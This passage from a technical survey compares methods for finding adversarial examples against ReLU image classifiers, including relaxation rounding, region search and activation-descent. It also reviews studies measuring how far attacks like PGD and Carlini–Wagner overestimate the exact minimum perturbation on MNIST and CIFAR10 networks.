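DeepSoI and BaB-Attack solve many relaxations before they reach an adversarial example. It takes less computation to solve one relaxation and convert its solution into an input, either by running the network on the input part of the solution or by rounding the solution at random. Two related attacks use no outer relaxation. One solves a small convex problem on each piece of the input space where the network is exactly linear, and the other uses gradient descent to find candidate changes to the activation pattern.

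### Reading off the input

The simplest conversion, which Bunel and colleagues use during branch and bound, discards the relaxed neuron values and runs the real network on the input x. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) explains that complete verifiers usually get lower bounds on the margin from relaxations and upper bounds from adversarial attacks. If the input from the relaxation is not adversarial, a gradient attack can still start from it.

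On the one-input network this candidate is useless, because the linear program returns the clean input, x = 0, at every radius. A gradient attack that starts there does not move, because most software assigns a ReLU a slope of 0 at its bend. The triangle relaxation allows the largest error at z = 0, so a solver that minimises the relaxed margin tends to return inputs that put ReLUs near their bends. These inputs may not be close to any adversarial example.

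A tighter bound does not necessarily give a better candidate. Bound propagation replaces the margin with a straight line in x, as in the previous section, and the candidate is the end of the ball where that line is lowest. The line depends on the slope α chosen for the second unit. At ε = 1.3 the results are:

| Slope α | Lower bound on the margin | Candidate x | Real margin at x |
|---|---|---|---|
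| 0 | −2.9 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.75 | −0.95 | any point in the ball | between −0.3 and 1 |
| 1 | −1.6 | −1.3 | 1 |

The loosest bound gives the best possible input at this radius, while the tightest gives no direction, so a verifier that optimises α for the proof may miss a good attack candidate. Testing the candidates from several slopes would add only one pass per candidate.

Bounds can also guide a gradient search directly. Take a small box from c − r to c + r inside the ball. Interval arithmetic bounds the margin over the box from below by

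1 − 3·ReLU(c + r) + 2·ReLU(c − r).

At c = −0.3 and r = 0.5, this bound equals 0.4 and has a slope of −3 in c, although the margin itself is flat at x = −0.3. Following the bound's slope moves the box to the right, and an ordinary gradient attack can take over once the centre passes 0. If r is below 0.3, the box does not reach the bend and the bound is flat too, while a large r gives a loose bound whose slope may point the wrong way. Interval bounds usually loosen with every layer, so the useful range of r is probably narrow in deep networks.

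Training methods also combine relaxations with attacks, but they run the attack first. SABR, which De Palma and colleagues discuss, places a small box around the attack's result and trains the network on interval bounds over that box.

### What a semidefinite relaxation stores

The triangle relaxation stores one number for each neuron. A semidefinite relaxation also stores a number for the product of each pair of neurons, because products can express a ReLU exactly. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, write h = ReLU(z) as

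h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h² = hz.

The last equation forces h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the right one.

For the one-input network, P is the matrix with entries P_ij = v_i·v_j, where v = (1, x, h1, h2). The first row of P is v, and h1² = h1·x becomes a linear equation between two entries. The limits on x and the margin are also linear in P. The only remaining non-convex requirement is that P has rank one, meaning that its entries are the pairwise products of a single list of numbers.

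The relaxation replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that P is positive semidefinite. Such a matrix is a table of dot products between vectors, so the relaxation in effect assigns each neuron a vector instead of a number. If the solution has rank one, all the vectors lie on one line, the dot products reduce to products of numbers, and the first row is a real computation of the network, whose input can be used without conversion. Increasing the dimension of the vectors from one to a large enough number therefore turns the original attack problem into the convex relaxation used for certificates.

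### Rounding the vectors

Most solutions have a higher rank. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, convert them into inputs by random rounding. Let u₀ be the unit vector that represents the constant 1, and let u_i represent the change to pixel i, with length at most ε. The part of u_i along u₀ is the value that simply reading off the solution would give. Awasthi and colleagues also use the rest of the vector, u_i⊥. They draw a random vector ζ with independent Gaussian entries and set the change to pixel i to

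⟨u_i, u₀⟩ + ⟨u_i⊥, ζ⟩.

All pixels share the same ζ, so pixels with similar vectors tend to move together. The algorithm tries many draws and keeps the best.

The average product of two rounded changes equals the corresponding matrix entry, so when the classifier is the sign of a quadratic polynomial, the polynomial's average value equals the relaxed optimum. That optimum is at least as good for the attacker as any real input in the ball, and a constant fraction of the draws do at least as well. Some pixels leave the ball, though, because each change is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most ε, and the largest of n such changes is on the order of ε√(log n).

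Awasthi and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, their algorithm either finds an adversarial example within C·ε·√(log n), for some constant C, or proves that none exists within ε. Running it at increasing radii would therefore keep the visible gap ε_A/ε_C to about C√(log n). For an MNIST image, n is 784 pixels and √(ln n) is about 2.6, but the constant could make the guarantee much weaker. A much better factor seems unlikely because it would improve on the best known algorithm for maximising a quadratic polynomial over inputs of ±1, which is a well-studied problem.

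For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues use the identity ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2. On the one-input network, the attacker's objective becomes

−f = −1 + 0.5x + 1.5|x| − |x|,

where the two absolute values come from different hidden units. The term 1.5|x| rewards the attacker and is not concave, so the method writes it as the maximum of 1.5yx over y between −1 and 1 and represents y and x by vectors. The term −|x| is already concave, so linear constraints can handle it.

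In the relaxed problem, the reward depends on the full length of the vector for x, but the penalty depends only on its component along u₀. The best vector is therefore perpendicular to u₀ and has length ε. The relaxed margin is 1 − 1.5ε, the same as for the triangle relaxation, and taking the component along u₀ as the input again gives x = 0.

The semidefinite solution contains the length ε, which the linear program does not provide. Rounding without further scaling gives x = εg, where g is drawn from a standard Gaussian. At ε = 1.3, x is adversarial whenever g is at least 0.77, which happens in 22% of draws. In most of these draws x exceeds 1.3, so the attacker has to clip it to the edge of the ball, where it is still adversarial. Two relaxations with the same bound can therefore differ greatly in how useful their solutions are to an attacker.

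The example also shows why the guarantee for quadratics does not carry over. The second unit added nothing to the margin in the relaxation, but it adds |x| after rounding, so the real margin at x = 1.3 is −0.3, not −0.95. For ReLU networks, Awasthi and colleagues can prove similar guarantees only under conditions on the solution of each semidefinite program, and they consider this limitation unsatisfactory.

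### Tests on two-layer networks

Awasthi and colleagues tested their rounding attack on MNIST with a network of 1,024 hidden units, which they trained to resist PGD. They ran PGD on the test images, then ran the rounding attack on some images where PGD had succeeded and some where it had failed.

| Radius | Images | Rounding attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Random sample where PGD succeeded | 297 of 300 |
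| 0.3 | Random sample where PGD failed | 244 of 800 |
| 0.01 | All images where PGD succeeded | 138 of 138 |
| 0.01 | 100 selected images where PGD failed | 45 of 100 |

At radius 0.3, the attack found new adversarial examples for 30.5% of the images that PGD had failed to break. The 45% rate at radius 0.01 isn't comparable, because Awasthi and colleagues chose the 100 images with the smallest gap between the top two scores. Both figures may understate the method's success rate, since it targeted only the class with the second-highest score.

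The PGD baseline may have been weak, though. Awasthi and colleagues do not report its number of steps or restarts with these results, and the network had been trained against PGD in particular. The result at radius 0.01 is especially surprising because few ReLUs can switch in such a small ball, so the margin should be nearly linear and easy for gradient attacks to minimise.

The two attacks may also have searched different sets of inputs. The semidefinite program limits the change to each pixel but does not require the new value to lie between 0 and 1. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an attack that can make them negative has a much larger set to search. If PGD kept pixels in that range and the rounding attack did not, some of the new examples would not be valid images. A modern comparison would enforce the same range for both attacks and use AutoAttack as the baseline.

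Rounding also weakens the certificate from the same run. To keep the rounded changes within a radius of 0.3, Awasthi and colleagues solved the program for a ball with 0.07 times that radius, so a proof from that program would cover a radius of only 0.021.

Each program took about 200 seconds to solve on a four-core desktop for one image and one target class. The program has a matrix with about 1,800 rows and covers only one hidden layer. Awasthi and colleagues leave attacks with guarantees for deeper networks to future work.

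### When the relaxation is exact

Dvijotham and colleagues give conditions under which the semidefinite relaxation has no error. They start from a local optimum of the real attack problem, the kind of point a gradient attack searches for. If the network is linear in a large enough region around that point, the point is also the global optimum and the relaxation gives the exact margin at that point.

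For one input and one hidden layer, their condition reduces to

|g|/ε ≥ Σ_j w_j²·max(c_j, 0)/(2s_j).

Here g is the slope of −f at the local optimum, w_j is the weight from the input to unit j, c_j is the unit's weight in −f, and s_j = |z_j| measures how far the unit is from its bend. Only units with positive c_j matter, because they make the attacker's problem non-concave.

On the one-input network, the local optimum at the edge of the ball is x = ε. At this point, g = 1 and s_j = ε, and only the first unit contributes, with c₁ = 3. The condition requires 1/ε ≥ 1.5/ε, which is false at every radius. This agrees with the relaxed margin, 1 − 1.5ε, which is always below the true minimum.

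If the clean input is instead x = 0.5 and the radius is 0.8, the ball runs from −0.3 to 1.3. The worst input is still 1.3, with a margin of −0.3. The left side of the condition is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the right side is 3/2.6 ≈ 1.15, so the relaxation is exact. The network has not changed, but less of the ball lies on the far side of the bend.

The condition could let a gradient attack produce a robustness certificate. An attacker could run PGD to a local optimum and then test the inequality, which for many inputs means checking that a matrix is positive semidefinite. If the inequality held, no better input would exist in the ball, so a positive margin would certify robustness at that radius. A failed test would be inconclusive, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

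Dvijotham and colleagues expect the condition to hold more often for adversarially trained networks, because other researchers have found that such training makes networks more linear near the data. They extend the theorem to deeper networks, where the condition must hold at each layer and involves choosing extra parameters. Their practical algorithm handles networks two orders of magnitude larger than standard semidefinite solvers can, but it solves a weaker relaxation, and the exactness theorems apply only to the full one.

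### One linear region at a time

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, search the exact network instead of a relaxation. They find the smallest adversarial perturbation within one linear region, a flat-sided set of inputs that share an activation pattern, then move to another region. Their constraints keep every ReLU in its current state, so any solution that satisfies them is already a real adversarial example and needs no conversion.

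The size of a perturbation here is its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The problem in each region is then a quadratic program, which a solver can handle efficiently. With the l∞ norm, it would be a linear program.

The attack starts from an adversarial example found by DeepFool, a fast and fairly crude attack, and proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the problem in the region that contains the clean input.
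2. Pick random points near the best adversarial examples so far, including some up to 1.5 times as far from the clean input as the best one.
3. Solve the problem in each point's region, and keep any closer adversarial example.
4. Sample again in a smaller neighbourhood of the best example, then return to step 2.

With Croce and Hein's settings, the attack checks at most about 1,500 regions. They considered moving systematically from each region to its neighbours, but the best point in a region usually lies where many faces meet, and the number of neighbouring regions there grows exponentially.

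The one-input network has two regions. For negative x the margin is always 1, so the problem has no solution there. When the attack samples a positive point, it solves for the smallest x with 1 − x ≤ 0 and returns x = 1, the true minimum.

On two small MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units, the attack matched the exact minimum from a MIP solver on all 50 test images. It took at most about 2 seconds per image, while the MIP solver took over 1,000 seconds.

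Croce and Hein then compared the region attack with the Carlini–Wagner attack on 18 larger networks, with 1, 5 or 10 hidden layers of 1,024 units each. The table gives the average ratio of the Carlini–Wagner distance to the region attack's distance, so the region attack did better where the value is above 1.

| Dataset and training | 1 layer | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.029 | 1.021 | 0.989 |
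| MNIST, adversarial | 1.066 | 1.013 | 0.997 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 1.064 | 1.034 | 1.023 |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 1.065 | 1.036 | 1.016 |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 1.090 | 1.082 | 1.073 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial | 1.080 | 1.065 | 1.079 |

The region attack had the better average on 16 of the 18 networks, by between 1.3% and 9%. Croce and Hein claim 17. They include the ten-layer adversarially trained MNIST network because the Carlini–Wagner attack found no adversarial example for 12.2% of its images, and the average leaves those images out. The gains are similar to the 6% median reduction that Wu and colleagues' verifier achieved starting from Carlini–Wagner bounds, although that experiment used the l∞ norm.

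Averages don't show how much the results differ between images. On the one-layer adversarially trained MNIST network, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for one image was less than half as large as the region attack's. Croce and Hein reran the region attack six times on the 79 images where its result was at least 5% worse than Carlini–Wagner's, starting each run from the latest result. It overtook Carlini–Wagner on 24 of them and was still improving slowly. The random search can therefore spend a long time in poor regions, and combining the two attacks would give better bounds than either alone.

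### Region search on large networks

The original attack stored every constraint explicitly, which limited it to about 10,000 hidden units. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, removed this limit with a GPU solver. The solver only multiplies the constraint matrix by vectors, which forward and backward passes through the network can do without storing the matrix.

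The solver works on the dual problem, whose value is always a lower bound on the smallest perturbation in the region. Once this bound exceeds the best distance found so far, the attack can abandon the region, as in branch and bound. Otherwise, the solver stops after 500 steps with an approximate answer. The attack runs the real network on that answer and, if it is not quite adversarial, tries points slightly further out along the same line.

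Croce and colleagues also stopped relying on DeepFool. They start from the nearest training image of another class and run a binary search along the line between it and the clean input to find where the decision changes. They then check up to 500 regions per starting point.

They compared the attack against PGD with 10,000 random restarts and Carlini–Wagner with 100,000 iterations. The table gives the share of 500 test images that survived each attack at selected l2 radii, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

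| Dataset and training | l2 radius | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.5 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial in l2 | 2.5 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 41.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial in l∞ | 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| MNIST, certified in l∞ | 1.5 | 60.0% | 83.4% | 47.8% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial in l∞ | 1.25 | 13.0% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR10, adversarial in l∞ | 1.25 | 32.4% | 12.0% | 13.0% |

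The most important result is for the MNIST network with l∞ adversarial training. At radius 2.0, more than half of the images appear robust under PGD, but almost none remain robust under the region attack. At radius 1.5, 25.8% remain robust under the region attack, compared with about 35% under the best combination of 11 attacks in an earlier study by other researchers. Most of a network's apparent robustness can therefore be due to weak attacks, and the region attack showed this without an outer relaxation.

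The advantage depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR10, Carlini–Wagner was slightly better on average, and Croce and colleagues suggest that weaker attacks can find nearly optimal perturbations for these networks because they are less robust. In their largest test, which used 100 images and a CIFAR10 network with 2.88 million units, the region attack and PGD with 1,000 restarts were never more than 3 percentage points apart. They left out Carlini–Wagner because it gave no meaningful results on that network with its default settings.

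Region search is also slow. On a CIFAR10 network with about 375,000 units, it took 150 hours for 500 images, or 18 minutes per image. Carlini–Wagner took 55 hours, and PGD took 18 hours for each radius. All these tests used the l2 norm and predate AutoAttack, so they do not show how much region search would lower AutoAttack's l∞ bounds.

### Letting gradient descent change the pattern

Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, keep gradient descent but give it information about neighbouring activation patterns. They add a variable η between 0 and 1 for each ReLU, where a value of at least ½ means active. They multiply the ReLU's input z by a steep S-shaped function of η, so the output is close to z when η is above ½ and close to 0 when it is below. Gradient descent can then adjust the activation pattern.

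The variables may disagree with the real network, so the objective includes a penalty. For each ReLU whose η has the wrong state, the penalty is

(|z|/‖∇z‖)·|η − ½|,

where ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the input. The fraction approximates how far the input would have to move to switch the ReLU. At each step, the attack updates the input and the η variables together. The η variables favour pattern changes that would help the attack, and the penalty pulls the input towards a place where those changes really happen. If the disagreement persists, the weight of the penalty grows.

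Ordinary gradient descent is stuck at x = −0.3 on the one-input network. There, Yu and Gao's rule for choosing pattern changes favours switching on the first unit, which has weight −3 in the margin. The penalty then pulls x towards 0, where the unit actually switches on, and beyond that point the ordinary gradient leads to x = 1.

The rule has to correct for the sign of z. With z = −0.3, a unit that is "on" would output −0.3, which no real ReLU can do, and the margin would appear to rise by 0.9. Yu and Gao's definition divides the derivative by z, which reverses the sign here and gives the correct result. Like the outer relaxations, their modified network can produce values that the real one cannot, but the attack still outputs an ordinary input.

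Yu and Gao compared their method with PGD and with a single-step gradient attack on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. On normally trained networks, PGD did about as well as their method. The largest difference was on an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.2, where PGD succeeded on 4.92% of images and their method on 27.93%.

This difference is large enough to raise doubts about the PGD baseline. Yu and Gao ran PGD until it converged, but they do not report its step size or number of restarts. Convergence does not show that the attack was strong, because PGD can also converge in a flat region. This may have happened on one of their digit examples, where PGD raised the loss only from 0.003 to 0.021, while the new method reached 22. Random restarts or Square Attack might also have escaped the flat region. Yu and Gao did not include Square Attack, which is particularly strong on MNIST.

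The extra variables also make each step slower. A step took about 17 times as long as a PGD step on MNIST, 13 times on CIFAR10 and 6 times on ImageNet. In the time the new method took for one run on MNIST, PGD could have had more than a dozen restarts. The ratio was lower on ImageNet because the method used pattern variables only for the last layer of a Wide ResNet-50-2 and treated all earlier layers as ordinary gradient descent does.

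## How far attacks are from the exact minimum

Every search described so far lowers attack bounds, but none can lower a bound below ε*. On small networks a complete verifier can compute ε* almost exactly, so researchers can get the attack excess directly by dividing an attack bound by ε*. In the largest such comparison, the better single attacks overestimated the minimum by 6% to 22% on average, and taking the best of seven attacks reduced this to 2% to 5%. Whether these figures apply to larger networks depends on which inputs and networks verifiers can handle.

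### Computing the minimum

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) computes the minimum by bisection. The search starts with an interval from 0 to the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack and uses Reluplex to halve it until it is shorter than 0.001. From a distance of 0.042, this takes six queries. The 0.001 tolerance is absolute, so for a minimum of 0.038 it leaves an uncertainty of about 2.6%.

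A MIP solver can instead minimise the distance directly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng and colleagues make the radius a variable e, require −e ≤ x′_j − x_j ≤ e for every pixel j, and minimise e over all inputs that the network misclassifies. Their solver found l∞ minima about 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

The drawback of direct minimisation is that the solver must fix the neuron bounds l and u before it knows the minimum, so they must hold for the largest radius it considers. For the one-input network with bounds for radius 1.3, the relaxed problem allows x = 0, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0, which has a margin of −0.5, so the first lower bound on the distance is 0. Bisection would rebuild the triangles at each radius and prove robustness up to 2/3 without any split. Direct minimisation finds the exact answer after a single split on the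 first ReLU, because the margin cannot reach 0 when that ReLU is inactive, and the smallest possible x is 1 when it is active.

A good attack makes the exact problem easier. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) first ran a pool of attacks, then limited the solver to a ball with a radius slightly larger than the smallest distance found, starting with a margin of 5%.

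If the solver runs out of time, ε* lies between the largest radius it has proved safe and the smallest distance at which it has found an adversarial example. Suppose the attack bound is 0.12, and the solver proves robustness up to 0.06, finds an adversarial example at 0.10, and times out at 0.08. The attack excess, 0.12/ε*, is then at least 1.2 and less than 2.

Even at a fixed radius, solver timeouts can leave the true error rate uncertain. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units, Tjeng and colleagues' solver hit its 20-minute limit on 16% of the test images. PGD had found an error rate of 11.51% at radius 0.1, and the solver raised this to 14.36%, but the true rate could be as high as 30.81%. PGD therefore missed existing adversarial examples for at least 2.9% of the test images and perhaps as many as 19.3%.

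### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and one trained against PGD. Each had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. They attacked ten images towards each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases per network and norm. The table covers only the cases in which Reluplex finished.

| Training and norm | Cases finished | Mean Carlini–Wagner distance | Mean exact distance | Average improvement |
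|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, l∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial, l∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For l∞, the improvement means that the attack's distance is on average about 1.12 times the exact minimum if the percentage is relative to the exact distance, or 1.13 times if it is relative to the attack's. The six l1 cases on the ordinary network are too few to support a conclusion. So few finished partly because Reluplex has no built-in way to express the l1 norm. Carlini and colleagues wrote each absolute value as |t| = ReLU(2t) − t, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels to a network that had fewer than 100 ReLUs.

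Many individual errors were larger than the averages. In many cases the exact minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, which means the attack's distance was 1.4 to 1.7 times the minimum. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the minimum was 21% to 47% smaller, depending on the target label. For most labels, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example and ended in a worse local minimum.

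Errors of this kind tend to affect many target labels of the same image at once, so the smallest of the nine distances, which is the untargeted attack bound, is probably also too high.

The gap between an attack's distance and the exact minimum matters less when comparing two networks. On the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean Carlini–Wagner distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack gave almost the right ratio because its distances were proportionally about as far above the minimum on both networks. Reluplex also confirmed that adversarial training reduced the minimum distance in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average.

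### PGD near the edge of the ball

Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD misses an adversarial example within its radius. They tested PGD on four MNIST networks with the same convolutional architecture and 4,804 ReLUs, each trained with Wong and Kolter's method for a different radius. The solver settled every test image, so timeouts add no uncertainty to the error rates in the "exact" column. The last column excludes images that the network misclassifies without any attack.

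| Radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

On a smaller, adversarially trained network, PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable images at radius 0.1, about the same as on the network trained for certification at that radius.

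To see which images PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable ones by exact minimum distance, in steps of 0.01, and measured how often PGD succeeded in each group from one random start per image. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum approached the radius. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, the set of starting points from which descent leads to that example. When the minimum is close to the radius, few inputs in the ball are adversarial, and the basins are probably small too.

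On the one-input network, PGD's success rate stays at 50% however close the radius is to ε*, because PGD succeeds from every positive starting point at any radius above 1. The decline on the trained networks therefore suggests that their basins shrink as the radius approaches ε*.

Training also affected PGD's performance. For images with the same minimum distance, well below both radii, PGD did worse on the network trained for the larger radius, even though it searched a larger ball there. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit the decline in PGD's performance by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the test radius, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

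The decline also explains why repeated runs of a fixed-radius attack tend to overestimate the minimum distance. If PGD usually fails until the radius is 10% above ε*, bisection with PGD will usually stop about 10% too high. However, the measured curves compare different images at one radius, so they do not give this percentage for any single image.

Restarts help if the basins are large enough. If each random start succeeds with probability 0.05, 20 starts all fail 36% of the time, and 100 starts all fail 0.6%. But Carlini and colleagues found that taking random steps before gradient descent did not help much. Descent did converge to the exact minimum after a small step towards it, so a good basin was close to the clean image but random steps rarely found it.

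The choice of attack may matter more than the number of starts. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack at radius 0.3 on an MNIST network trained to be provably robust, and it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of test images. At the same radius, PGD missed them for 3.09% on Tjeng and colleagues' network. The networks differ, but the second was also trained to be provably robust, so such training alone does not make attacks fail often.

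### Combining seven attacks

Marro and Lombardi made the largest comparison with exact l∞ distances. They trained nine small networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR10, combining three architectures for each dataset with three training methods: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and a version of adversarial training that also makes ReLUs easier for a verifier to handle. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. After removing images on which the solver crashed, they had 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR10 images. The whole process took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

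The table shows how far each attack's mean distance exceeded the exact mean, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset. The Basic Iterative Method is a version of PGD that starts at the clean image. DeepFool repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an adversarial input and follows the boundary towards the clean image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
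|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |
| One gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Best of all seven per image | 4.1% | 2.2% |

PGD was about twice as close to the minimum as DeepFool on MNIST, but DeepFool was three times as close as PGD on CIFAR10. The Basic Iterative Method's CIFAR10 figure covers only the 92% of images for which it found an adversarial example.

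An attack with a poor average can still be valuable in a pool. On MNIST, Brendel–Bethge was worse than PGD on average because it failed badly on some images, but it came within 1/255 of the exact distance on 59% of images, compared with 52% for PGD. The other attacks in the pool made up for its failures but did not match its best results, so removing it raised the pool's excess from 4.1% to 6.8%, the largest increase from removing any attack. Removing PGD raised it only to 4.3%.

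More computing time made less difference than the choice of attacks. Marro and Lombardi repeated the test with settings that needed about eight hours on one desktop computer with a GPU. The pool's excess rose from 4.1% to 4.7% on MNIST and fell from 2.2% to 2.0% on CIFAR10. Some single attacks worsened more. For example, the Carlini–Wagner attack's excess on MNIST rose from 17.5% to 22.6% with 100 iterations instead of 1,000.

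Adversarial training raised the attack pool's excess over the exact minimum on all six architectures. The largest increase was on a small convolutional MNIST network, from 4.5% to 8.8%. On one CIFAR10 architecture, the excess rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no such difference, but they tested one attack on ten images.

### Distributions of the minimum

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated ε* separately for each image, because an average distance can hide large differences between inputs. They used 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training and up to 100 training and 100 test images per network, giving 2,301 combinations of network and image. For each combination, they searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399 with a complete verifier, allowing one hour per query.

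The search runs two queries at once, each at a different radius. If the verifier proves the larger radius safe, the smaller one must be safe too, so the search cancels the smaller query. If the verifier finds an adversarial example at the smaller radius, the search cancels the larger query. In tests on the training images, the search took about 12 queries and three and a half processor hours per image.

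Bosman and colleagues define the verification gap as the difference between the smallest radius at which the verifier found an adversarial example and the largest it proved safe. The gap equalled the grid spacing of 0.002 except in 61 cases (2.6%), where timeouts or memory errors left it wider. A spacing of 0.002 is too coarse to measure a small excess. If ε* is about 0.05, the gap is 4% of ε*, as large as the average excess of Marro and Lombardi's pool on MNIST.

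The verifier supplies both ends of this interval, so the gap measures the range the verifier has not resolved, not how far a separate attack's result is above the exact minimum. A direct comparison on the same images should be easy, because the group's software package, VERONA, can measure robustness with either attacks or verifiers, according to PyPI's *Neural Network Robustness Analysis Framework*.

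The minimum distances on 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution. This means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so most images have fairly similar minima and a few have much larger ones. The shape of this distribution determines how much an attack's excess over the minimum changes the measured robust accuracy.

### From excess to robust accuracy

If an attack's distances are always α times the minimum distance ε*, then at radius ε it misses every image whose ε* lies between ε/α and ε. The robust accuracy it reports at ε is therefore the true robust accuracy at the smaller radius ε/α.

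The table gives the robust accuracy that an evaluation would report at two radii for a hypothetical network. The network classifies every clean image correctly, and its minimum distances are log-normal with a median of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the logarithm.

| Attack excess | At radius 0.1 | At radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (exact) | 29% | 1.1% |
| 1.04 | 32% | 1.4% |
| 1.10 | 37% | 2.0% |
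| 1.28 | 52% | 4.7% |

An excess of 1.04, similar to that of Marro and Lombardi's pool, adds 3 percentage points to the reported accuracy at radius 0.1. An excess of 1.28 adds 23 points, so a network that fails on most images appears to resist attack on more than half. At radius 0.2, the same excess adds less than 4 points because few images have minima in that range, but the reported accuracy is about four times the true accuracy.

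A real attack's excess varies from image to image. If an attack is exact on 90% of images and finds a perturbation twice the minimum size on the rest, its average excess is 1.1, but it can misjudge at most 10% of images at any radius. An attack that is 10% too high on every image has the same average but could misjudge far more images if many minima lie just below the test radius.

### Comparison with the AutoAttack reductions

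Wu and colleagues' median reduction of 22% implies an attack excess of at least 1.28, far above the 1.02 to 1.05 that Marro and Lombardi measured for their pool. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies average, since the 22% presumably covers only the bounds that fell. Over all 120 bounds, the mean reduction is about 14%, which implies a mean excess of at least 1.16.

That is not far above the 1.11 for PGD alone on MNIST, but AutoAttack is also a pool of attacks and should do better than PGD alone. Wu and colleagues' binary search may have reduced this advantage, because it never returned to a smaller radius after a failure. Marro and Lombardi first ran their fixed-radius attacks at a series of shrinking radii, then used binary search, and modified each attack to return the closest adversarial example it found. They also included Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and Brendel–Bethge,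 which minimise distance without searching over radii. An unlucky failure in one binary search was therefore less likely to determine the final bound.

The networks also differ in depth. Wu and colleagues' networks had two, four or six hidden layers, while 15 of Marro and Lombardi's 18 had one and the other three had two. Extra layers let ReLUs in one layer change how later ones respond, which may create more local minima. Marro and Lombardi also spent about three months choosing settings for their attacks, while AutoAttack ran with its defaults.

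The existing results cannot separate these causes. Marro and Lombardi published their exact and heuristic adversarial examples in the UG100 dataset. Running AutoAttack with Wu and colleagues' binary search on the same networks and images would show whether the search, the attacks or the networks produced the larger excess.

Estimates for the Carlini–Wagner attack also vary. On MNIST in the l∞ norm, its distances averaged about 1.12 times the exact minimum in Carlini and colleagues' tests and 1.18 times in Marro and Lombardi's, while Wu and colleagues' median reduction of 6% implies a ratio of at least 1.06. The attacks were not identical, because Marro and Lombardi wrote their own version and ran it without a target label.

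The norm probably also affects how close an attack gets to the minimum, but there is little evidence for this. On Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the attack was closer to the minimum in l1 than in l∞. Croce and Hein's region attack matched the exact l2 minimum on all 50 images they checked, so an attack can come very close to the minimum on networks with 50 to 65 hidden units.

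### Which inputs have exact values

Exact distances are known only for inputs on which a verifier finishes, and those inputs are not a random sample. On Carlini and colleagues' ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 of 90 cases in l∞. The mean Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.042 for those 38 cases and 0.063 for all 90, so the 52 unfinished cases averaged about 0.078, nearly twice as far. The amount by which the attack's distance exceeds the exact minimum could be higher or lower for the unfinished cases than for the finished ones.

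Marro and Lombardi excluded images without a proven optimum, which were on average 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR10 cases. For one CIFAR10 network, the solver finished on only 56% of images, and the pool's excess on those images averaged 1.4%. If the excess on the remaining 44% were 20%, the average for the whole sample would be almost 10%. A much higher excess on the unfinished images is plausible because the attack distance sets the size of the ball the solver has to search. A poor attack result therefore makes the problem harder to solve and the image more likely to be excluded.

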